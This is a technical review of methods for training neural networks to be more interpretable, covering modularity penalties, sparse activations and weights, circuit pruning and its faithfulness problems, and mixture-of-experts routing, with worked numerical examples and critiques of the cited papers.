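In the addition task, the network developed three parallel branches. Removing one cut accuracy from 100 percent to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on the branch. Each branch seems to only narrow down the answer, with the output layer adding up the evidence from all three. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each branch could reliably find the answer alone, the remaining two would still produce it after one was removed. Under either explanation, the branches are separate in the wiring and all needed for accurate answers, but they work on the same concept, the sum.

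The permutation network kept nine active embedding neurons, which is also the number of entries in the 3×3 matrices that mathematicians use to represent this group. One of these neurons encodes whether a permutation is even or odd. The learned embeddings differ in content from the matrices, despite the suggestive match in number. The best linear fit from the matrices to the embeddings left 56 percent of the embeddings' squared size unexplained.

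In the regression task, a small transformer had to infer a slope from one example and apply it to a new input. The slope stayed spread out in the sparse network. Several neurons correlated with it, but no single neuron determined it, and certain pairs encoded it nonlinearly. A person can easily see which neurons are active but still has to work out how they encode the slope.

The wiring also depends on chance. In the addition task, noise with a standard deviation of one millionth in the starting weights noticeably changed the connections in the later layers, although the networks kept a similar treelike shape.

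### Rewarding weight inside preset blocks

The clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues goes back to groups but fixes them before training. It rewards the share of squared weight that lies inside them:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{\text{inside blocks}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\, C$$

In the 4×4 matrix above, the squared weights inside the two blocks add up to 15 + 18 = 33 and those outside add up to 4, so C = 33/37 ≈ 0.89. Halving the four outside weights raises C to 33/34 ≈ 0.97 without removing any links. With k equal blocks, random weights give a C of about 1/k.

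Raising C for four blocks from the chance level of 0.24 to 0.97 took only two epochs of fine-tuning in Pythia-70m, a small language model. If a layer's inputs are independent and equally variable, 1 − C is the share of the variance in its sums that comes from other blocks, here about 3 percent. That share is small, but the leaked digits in concept bottlenecks came from much smaller differences.

A network with ReLU neurons can also lower the penalty without changing its function. If a neuron's only input comes from the other block, dividing that weight by 100 and multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by 100 leaves its effect on the rest of the network unchanged, but reduces the squared weight between blocks by a factor of 10,000. The outgoing weights belong to the next matrix, so their increase isn't penalized if the loss doesn't cover that matrix. It is unclear whether training finds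 this shortcut in practice.

The effect of the loss therefore depends heavily on which matrices it covers. In the CIFAR-10 image classifier, it covered only one 64×64 matrix. The matrix before it has 262,144 of the model's 271,424 parameters and connects every image feature to all 64 neurons that feed the blocks. Each block can therefore receive any information about the photograph even if no links connect the blocks, and the unrestricted layers afterwards can combine the blocks' outputs in any way. In the language models, the loss covered the input and output matrices of the MLPs, but attention could still move information between the parts of the residual stream that feed different blocks.

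A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition is the exception. The loss covered every component, and the model solved the task completely with almost no weight outside the blocks. Although the penalty changed the wiring, the model's embeddings suggest that it learned the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.

### Smaller circuits without more specialization

To test whether the image classifier's blocks had meaningful roles, Golechha and colleagues switched them off one at a time, and also ran the model with only one block on. One block could recognize trucks by itself, and the model failed on trucks without it, but an ordinary network divided into groups in the same way showed similar specialization. In Gemma, a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the blocks hardly specialized by question type with or without the loss, and the loss made performance worse.

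The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself about what they show. According to the main text, most examples in the modular model could be solved only by one or two blocks, while in the ordinary model three or four blocks were interchangeable. But an appendix concludes that the modular model's blocks were more interchangeable.

The modular model did have smaller circuits. For each class, an automated procedure removed every connection that didn't contribute to recognizing it and counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary classifier's circuits had 61 percent more parameters on average, which makes the modular circuits roughly 38 percent smaller. The loss penalizes only the 3,072 weights between the four blocks of a 64×64 matrix, about 1.1 percent of the model, so deleting them can't explain the whole reduction. (The paper gives 1,024, which is the number inside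 the blocks.) A likely explanation is that classes need fewer of the 64 neurons feeding the blocks. Each of these neurons has 4,096 incoming weights that the loss doesn't penalize, so the pruning removes thousands of weights for each neuron a class doesn't need.

Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they can still share most of their parts. An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Golechha withdrew it in July 2025, explaining that some interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well in further experiments. The 2025 paper still claims that the circuits are smaller but gives no figure for the overlap between them, so there is no good evidence that they are disjoint.

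Golechha and colleagues also argue that a modular matrix leaves room for exponentially fewer nearly perpendicular directions, which would make it much easier to search for features with sparse autoencoders. They add up the number of directions within each block. But constraining the weights doesn't confine the activations to one block at a time. The identity matrix, which copies its input, has C = 1 for any such division into blocks and preserves every direction, including those that span several blocks, so features in superposition can pass unchanged through a perfectly modular layer.

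### Making modules compete for inputs

If modular wiring doesn't produce specialization, a penalty could instead reward the network for using its modules differently. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the weights unrestricted. They divide a layer's neurons into K modules, keep only the module with the longest activation vector for each input, and set the others to zero, both during and after training. This is a hard constraint in addition to the penalty. It resembles the routing in mixture-of-experts models but has no separate router.

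The penalty works on q, a softened version of the choice that gives each module a probability:

$$R = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(q(x))}_{\text{indecision on each input}} - \underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{evenness of overall use}}$$

H is entropy, and q̄ is the average of q over a batch of inputs. Suppose there are two inputs and two modules. If the first input goes to module 1 with probability 0.9 and the second goes to module 2 with probability 0.9, the average entropy of q is 0.47 bits. The modules are used equally overall, so the entropy of q̄ is 1 bit and R = 0.47 − 1 = −0.53. If both inputs go to module 1 with probability 0.9, R = 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. If both are split evenly between the modules, R = 1 − 1 = 0. The penalty is therefore lowest when the choices are confident and differ between inputs. Only the task loss uses the class labels.

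Rossigneux and Haroun trained a small image classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, with four modules in its second fully connected layer, and retrained the same network with the clusterability loss. Accuracy was 58.8 percent with ordinary training, 57.7 percent with the clusterability loss and 57.8 percent with competition. These differences are about one point, although the paper's introduction states that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy. On CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, the network with the clusterability loss scored slightly above the ordinary one.

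The identity of the winning module carried 0.94 bits of information about the class with competition, compared with 0.07 with the clusterability loss and 0.05 with ordinary training. The maximum for four equally used modules is 2 bits. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

Removing modules tests whether these assignments matter. In one run per method, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, then removed one module at a time. For each removal, they compared the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes assigned to that module with the drop on all other classes.

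| Training | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Competition | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

In the second layer, the gap with competition is practically the same as in an ordinary network, even though the choice of module is much more informative. The third layer gives clearer support. The clusterability loss has the largest gap in the second layer, but its blocks were very uneven. One block was the most used for 69 of the 100 classes in that layer, and one in the third layer was the most used for 86. With competition, each module had 23 to 28 classes. These modules are still not pure, since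 removing one also hurt other classes by 9 to 11 points, presumably because many photographs from those classes go to it too.

A control experiment kept the penalty but left all modules active during training. The identity of the strongest module was still highly informative about the class, but accuracy fell when the other modules were switched off, because the modules had learned to rely on each other. Conversely, a model with competition in both layers reached 59.4 percent accuracy with one active module per layer but only 36.2 percent with all modules active.

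Rossigneux and Haroun claim only that the choice of module becomes informative and that the network works with one module at a time. They divided just one to three layers into modules, so they do not claim to have recovered complete circuits.

### Groups by input and groups by effect

Competition groups inputs by which neurons respond most strongly, while ablation measures how those neurons affect the output, so the two can disagree. In a language model, for example, neurons A and B might respond to Spanish and neurons C and D to English, while A and C mainly affect punctuation and B and D mainly affect the choice of nouns. Grouping by input puts A with B, and grouping by effect puts A with C. Both groupings describe the network correctly, but only the first contains a "Spanish module".

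In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared several methods that group units by upstream information (how they depend on the input) with several that use downstream information (how they affect the output). Methods within each family usually agreed with each other, but there was little agreement between the two families. We therefore can't assume that a module found by one criterion is also a module by the other. This is a serious problem for claims of localization, because purity is usually judged from what a module responds to and causal use from what it affects.

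They also found that dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, increased modularity dramatically, while penalties on the weights had smaller effects. Dropout has no term that rewards modular wiring. It may increase modularity by encouraging the network to keep spare copies of information, since the network can't depend on a neuron that may be switched off. Groups of neurons with the same information would then score as modules, even though the copies make it harder to remove a concept by deleting any one part.

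## Sparsity imposed on neurons and weights

Modularity penalties discourage links between groups of neurons but don't limit how many neurons within a group can respond to the same input. Sparsity constraints instead try to make each neuron or weight understandable by itself, by limiting how many neurons can be active at once or how many weights can be nonzero. SoLU, the activation function used earlier as an example of relocation, was one of the first such attempts, and its designers looked for relocation themselves.

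### Neurons that compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used it in place of the usual activation function in a transformer's MLPs. ReLU treats every neuron separately. The softmax function instead converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest numbers disproportionately large shares. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, multiplies each neuron's input by its share:

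$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a layer of four neurons, if one neuron receives 4 and the others 0, its share is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or 0.948, and its output is 3.79. If two neurons receive 1 each and the others 0, each of the two has a share of e/(2e + 2), or 0.366, and an output of only 0.37. A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over two neurons loses almost two thirds of its size, so training should favor giving each important feature its own neuron.

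SoLU alone made the models much worse, about as bad as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalization directly after SoLU, hoping to make training easier, and the loss of performance disappeared. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the new models matched ordinary ones to within about 5 percent of model size. The same two inputs illustrate what the normalization does. It subtracts the average of the four values and divides by their standard deviation:

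| Input | After SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU made the second vector about one-seventh as long as the first. The normalization then gives both a length of 2, so the next matrix receives the spread-out feature at full strength.

The normalization cancels any factor that all the neurons share, and the denominator of the softmax is such a factor. The complete function is therefore the same as if the denominator had never been there:

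$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

Some competition remains, because the exponential exaggerates differences within a single vector. In the input (4, 1, 1, 0), the first neuron is 4 times as large as the second, but it ends up 80 times as large before the averages are subtracted. A spread-out feature nearly vanishes when a strong neuron is active and returns to full size when no strong neuron is active. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the models have two tiers of features, one aligned to neurons and the other hidden in small activations.

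### Ratings made before the normalization

Human evaluators judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35 to 60 percent. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the share was 33 percent without SoLU and 42 percent with it, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of that size, so SoLU may not account for the whole gain.

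The evaluators saw activations from before the extra normalization, but the rest of the network receives them after it. To check whether this matters, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but hidden features would produce this result.

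Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looks only at the visible activations could wrongly believe they understand every feature. They also lost confidence in the rating method after publication because it covers only strong activations. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept may respond weakly to many others, especially if the architecture encourages that pattern. The ratings are therefore evidence that the neurons' strongest activations became purer, but not that the neurons did as a whole.

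The change in performance fits the same explanation. The models got worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the normalization restored them, which suggests that the models needed those features. The evidence is circumstantial, since the normalization may also have helped for the reason Elhage and colleagues originally expected.

### Setting the other neurons to zero

Setting activations to exactly zero is a stricter form of sparsity, because a normalization that only rescales can't make them nonzero again. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses it in a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and for each token it keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Masiak and colleagues applied the same top-k rule to a fine-tuning adapter, whereas *Sparse Transformer* applies it to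 every MLP from the start of training.

The rule doesn't force each neuron to represent one concept, because a network could still encode concepts in combinations of neurons. Eight active neurons out of 8,192 allow roughly 2⁸⁹ combinations. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when only one could be active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested their neurons by having a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use only the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in 20 new passages. The guesses were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Widening the ordinary model to 8,192 neurons raised its score to only 67 percent, so the sparsity matters more than the extra width.

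Sparsity reduced performance only modestly within the range tested. A simple formula fitted to the losses of 35 models implies that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. However, these models write only simple stories, and the active passages in the test were weighted toward strong activations, though less heavily than those in SoLU's ratings.

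Korznikov and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, with a normalized squared error of 7.8 percent. They then recorded which ordinary neurons were active along with each sparse one. A typical sparse neuron corresponded mostly to about 20 ordinary neurons, while a typical ordinary neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. For example, one ordinary neuron mixed body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and time expressions after "upon". This directly demonstrates that a network can carry out nearly the same computation in either a readable or an unreadable code.

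Because researchers know the sparse layer's true units, they can also test the tools used on ordinary models. Sparse autoencoders did poorly, even with the right number of features and the right sparsity. Their directions had an average best cosine similarity of 0.47 with the directions the neurons write, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. Transcoders, which learn to predict the layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.71.

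### One weight in a thousand

Limiting activations still allows every neuron to read from the entire residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections by training transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also mildly limited activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero wherever they applied the limit.

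The sparsity constraint gives the residual stream natural axes. In an ordinary transformer, a single entry of the stream, called a channel, needn't mean anything, because the stream can be rotated and the weights adjusted to match without changing the model's output. The same is true of a single number in a plain low-rank map. Rotating a sparse model would make most of the zeros in its matrices nonzero, which the constraint forbids. Because each neuron can read from only a few channels, the constraint also favors representing each concept in a single channel.

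To find the part of a model that performs a task, Gao and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and the nonzero weights, or edges, that connect them. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. Circuit pruning works as follows:

1. Give every node a switch that can be on or off.
2. Replace each switched-off node's activity with its average over the training data.
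3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Choose the smallest set that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

They did this for 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. At equal overall prediction loss, the circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary dense model without the constraint. The selected nodes could do the task within the model. They were also necessary for it, since switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance.

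### Closing a string with nine connections

The simplest circuit predicts which quotation mark should close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for a person to follow the whole computation. The first MLP computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects the start of a string. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the string. The sign of the copied number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

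Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a second head uses a high average to detect a nested list. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists, because additional tokens dilute the average. When they tested the full, unpruned model, it failed in this way, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their explanation than the circuit's performance on its own task, because an explanation fitted to short lists correctly predicted a mistake on long ones.

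The circuits are less separate from the rest of the model than their size suggests. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that its four main components have, and the main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges. Some nodes in the quotation circuit respond to only one thing across the training data, but others do not. For more complicated tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also served other functions. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work.

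### Why sparse models stay small

Sparse models of this kind take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors gain most of their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits for these blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other circuits can perform about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized hardware could not match the efficiency of dense models, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight individually.

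Interpretability is also hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, so larger models may still help up to a point. A November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still lists both the cost and the size limit as unsolved.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model. They also trained "bridges", simple maps that translate activations between the two models, in both directions, before every attention component and every MLP. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark where it should have produced a double one.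 A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a second model. It approximates a trained weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each intermediate value between the two matrices depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs, so researchers can remove it as they would a neuron. At equal accuracy, the method needed less than 1 percent of the data that transcoders and other trained replacements require, and its circuits generally had fewer edges. It worked on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the circuits belong to an approximation of the original model, so researchers have to check how closely the two match on the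 task they are studying.

### A circuit for a task the model never learned

A small circuit may perform a task well without matching how the full model performs it. In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories and tested the circuits for this mismatch. The sparse models' circuits were still mostly smaller, even when Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

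Drori then gave one of the other tasks a nonsensical rule. The original prompts name a person and require the right pronoun, "he" or "she". In the altered version, the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. English stories don't follow this rule, so a model trained on them should not have learned it, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The nonsense task did require a larger circuit than the original task, which took about 10 nodes.

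This is less mysterious if we think of the switches as trained parameters. Choosing 30 nodes out of, say, 10,000 takes about 290 bits. The prompts used only ten names, and listing which of two words follows each name takes 10 bits. The search therefore has more than enough freedom to build the rule from whatever the nodes happen to compute, including by removing nodes that would cancel the effects of those it keeps.

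Even circuits for real tasks misrepresented the models. In one sparse model, an attention head attended strongly back to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal except at names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for men's names in the full model and negative for women's names in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements only in the circuit. Labeling such a node by its activity in the circuit would give it the wrong label for the model.

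The clearest failure concerned prompts with two people, in which the last pronoun should refer to the first person. Drori pruned using only prompts with one man and one woman. There, a circuit can find the right pronoun from the first name, or it can choose the gender opposite to the second name's. When both people have the same gender, only the first method works. The full model answered 81 percent of these same-gender prompts correctly, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that almost always answered same-gender prompts wrongly. Runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data could lead to opposite explanations.

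Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average in the original experiments. Drori chose zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, but averages might have given more faithful ones. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against choosing whichever method gives the smallest circuit than against every circuit that Gao and colleagues found. The bracket circuit has separate support from the predicted failure on long lists, which didn't depend on pruning.

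Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits "are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a stricter test that replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's activity with its activity on randomly chosen other inputs and requires the behavior to survive. Replacing the activity with its average is an easier test to pass because averaging removes this variation.

### How normalization helps a small circuit

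Layer normalization, which hid features in the SoLU models, also makes pruned circuits look better than they are. Suppose that just before the last normalization, the full model's residual vector has a length of 20. Twenty nodes have each added 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, or a tenth of the vector's length. Pruning keeps only two of these nodes, which add 0.2, but it also removes so much else that the vector's length falls to 1. The nodes' contribution is now a fifth of the length, so after normalization the two nodes favor the right answer twice as strongly as all twenty did.

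Drori found that the residual vector does shrink in pruned models. To stop normalization from scaling the smaller vector back up, Drori ran the full model on each input, recorded the number each normalization divided by, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. With these fixed numbers, the two nodes in the example would contribute only a tenth of the original signal.

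Fixed factors did not solve the whole problem, since they made circuits more likely to answer same-gender prompts correctly in a larger model but less likely in a smaller one. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Answering that question would require a better measure of faithfulness, a pruning method that scores well on it, and a new comparison between sparse and dense models.

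### Sparse from the start or sparse afterwards

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, made such a comparison for a different kind of sparsity, with safeguards against the problems that Drori described. Zhang took a trained image classifier, the vision transformer DeiT-III, and permanently removed 70 or 90 percent of its weights. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. The normalizations could not amplify a pruned vector more than the full model would have, and Zhang compared circuits only when they matched their models equally well.

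The remaining weights fell into more distinct clusters, but the circuits did not contain a smaller share of the nodes. A circuit for one class of image contained 15.0 percent of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6 to 15.9 percent in the sparse ones. The sparse circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but removing 70 or 90 percent of the weights at random would cause about the same reduction.

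These figures complicate the comparison by Gao and colleagues, who counted edges. A dense model has an edge between almost every pair of nodes that could be connected, so its circuit would have many more edges even if it used the same number of nodes. Drori's node counts suggest that this doesn't fully explain the difference for sparsely trained models, though the counts depend on the flawed pruning method. Dense models may also be less difficult to interpret than the comparison implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

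Zhang suggests that a network can organize its computation around sparsity during training, whereas removing weights after training only removes parts of a computation organized for a dense network. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training this classifier with sparse weights from the start.

Zhang also checked circuits in a way that doesn't depend on how well they perform alone. After removing 70 percent of the weights without retraining, Zhang restored those that belonged to one class's circuit in the dense model. With the removal method used for the main results, this reversed 93 percent of the damage to the classes' scores. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed at most 42 percent. So careful circuit pruning can find parts that a decision depends on, even if those parts are large and shared with other decisions.

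### Descriptions of single weights

If the choice of circuit is unreliable, an alternative is to study each weight's effect across all the text a model handles. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each expressing a condition that might describe those places.

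To test a condition, they restored the zeroed weight only where the condition was true, and then only where it was false. To pass, a condition had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25 percent in the second. It also had to hold for no more than half of all tokens, which excluded conditions so broad that they would recover everything. For example, zeroing one weight changed the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it at the words "import" and "from" reversed the entire change, and restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it.

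The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31 percent of weights in sparse models have a short description that identifies their use. The detailed results, published in July 2026, depend on how strict the test is. The table shows what percentage of sampled nonzero weights passed on one new sample of text and what percentage passed reliably across ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
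| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so comparing them is the most informative. On the stricter test, the share of describable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of this gap probably reflects how much each weight affects the predictions rather than how clear its role is. A dense model distributes its computation over many more weights, so zeroing one changes the predictions very little and leaves little to describe. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with large effects passed, but the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

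The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the conditions, but the four models always ranked in the same order. The percentages may also be too low, because a short Python function can't easily express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person".

Examining a neuron's weights can reveal several functions in a neuron that seems to have one. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and an evaluator who saw only its activations would call it monosemantic. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 input weights, out of 86, that affect it most. Some raise its activity at verbs of speech, others lower it at verbs of thought, such as "believed", and others respond to commas and periods. The neuron's activation combines these effects and doesn't show them separately.

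These descriptions show when a weight matters but not what it computes. One weight in the quotation circuit of Gao and colleagues helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. No condition on the current token alone could describe when this weight matters, because the same mark can open or close a string. When the condition could also refer to the eight preceding tokens, the weight scored 83 percent, above the 75 percent threshold. The condition still doesn't explain how the model keeps track of an open string, which depends on the attention head and the other nodes in the circuit.

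## Are neurons inside experts easier to interpret?

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's MLP with many separate MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Skipping whole experts saves time on graphics processors because each expert is an ordinary dense network, whereas scattered zeros in weight matrices save little. In 2026, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked language models with published architectures all used this design. Developers chose it for efficiency, but it might also make neurons easier to interpret, because a neuron that processes fewer kinds of text may respond to fewer concepts.

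### One token and four experts

A small matrix, the router, has one row per expert. It multiplies the token's residual vector x by this matrix to get a score sᵢ for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer runs the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

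Take a residual stream of only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and four experts whose router rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 1). With k = 2, the layer runs the first two:

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.644 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.237 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.087 | not run |
| 4 | −1 | 0.032 | not run |

The layer's output is 0.644 · (1, 0) + 0.237 · (0, 2) = (0.64, 0.47), and adding it to the residual stream gives (2.64, 1.47). Some models first rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27 here.

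Without any correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty. The standard version, which Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, also use, is

$$L_{\text{balance}}=\alpha\,N\sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e\,P_e$$

where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of inputs that go to expert e, Pₑ is the expert's average weight, and α sets the strength. With four experts and k = 1, the penalty is α when everything is spread evenly and 4α when one expert gets every input with full weight.

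Spreading tokens evenly across experts can conflict with purity. OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts per layer and runs 8 of them on each token, so with perfect balance each expert would process an eighth of all tokens. If 1 percent of the tokens were Spanish, an expert that received all of them would still get 92 percent of its tokens from other languages.

### What routing leaves open

Routing determines which expert weights process a token. Several other paths stay open:

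- Attention brings in information from other tokens, including tokens that went through different experts.
- The residual stream carries what earlier layers wrote past all the experts in the current layer.
- Some models have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B has two and GLM-4.7-Flash has one.
- Each chosen expert reads the whole residual vector, including information that the router can't use.

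If the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and there are 64 experts, the router's scores depend on at most 64 directions in the stream. Ye and colleagues separated these directions from the rest in six models and found that the text's language and the token's identity lay mainly in the directions that don't affect the scores. An expert can therefore learn about properties that had no influence on which tokens it received.

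### Cleaner features in a toy model

Routing could still reduce superposition, because features in different experts don't interfere if those experts never run together. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by adding experts to the small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input x is a list of n independent features, most of them zero at any time. Each expert compresses the list into m numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

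$$h^e=W^e x, \qquad \hat x^e=\text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^{T}h^e+b^e\big)$$

The output is a weighted sum of the active experts' reconstructions, and training minimizes the squared error.

Each column of Wᵉ is the direction that the expert assigns to one feature. Its length is close to 1 if the expert stores the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features. Dividing by m gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. For a model with several experts, the measure is

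$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where pₑ measures how much the model uses expert e.

With 100 input features, a dense network of 20 dimensions had more features per dimension than three models that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. But the dense network also reconstructed the input better at every level of feature sparsity, so the extra features it stored in superposition were apparently useful. Its advantage in reconstruction shrank as the number of experts grew.

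The trend with the number of experts is less certain than the difference from the dense network. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the model uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k, the number of experts used for each input, while the weights add up to 1. If the calculation used the weights, the result is too low by a factor of k, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three models. The share of active experts stayed between 20 and 25 percent, so this experiment tested the number of experts and not how sparse the routing was.

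Chaudhari and colleagues varied the routing sparsity in even smaller networks, with two or three features and one active expert. As they changed how rare and how important one feature was, the dense network switched abruptly between leaving it out, storing it in its own dimension and storing it in superposition. With several experts, these abrupt switches disappeared, and some experts had much less superposition than the dense network. But each expert was as wide as the whole dense network, so adding experts also increased total capacity.

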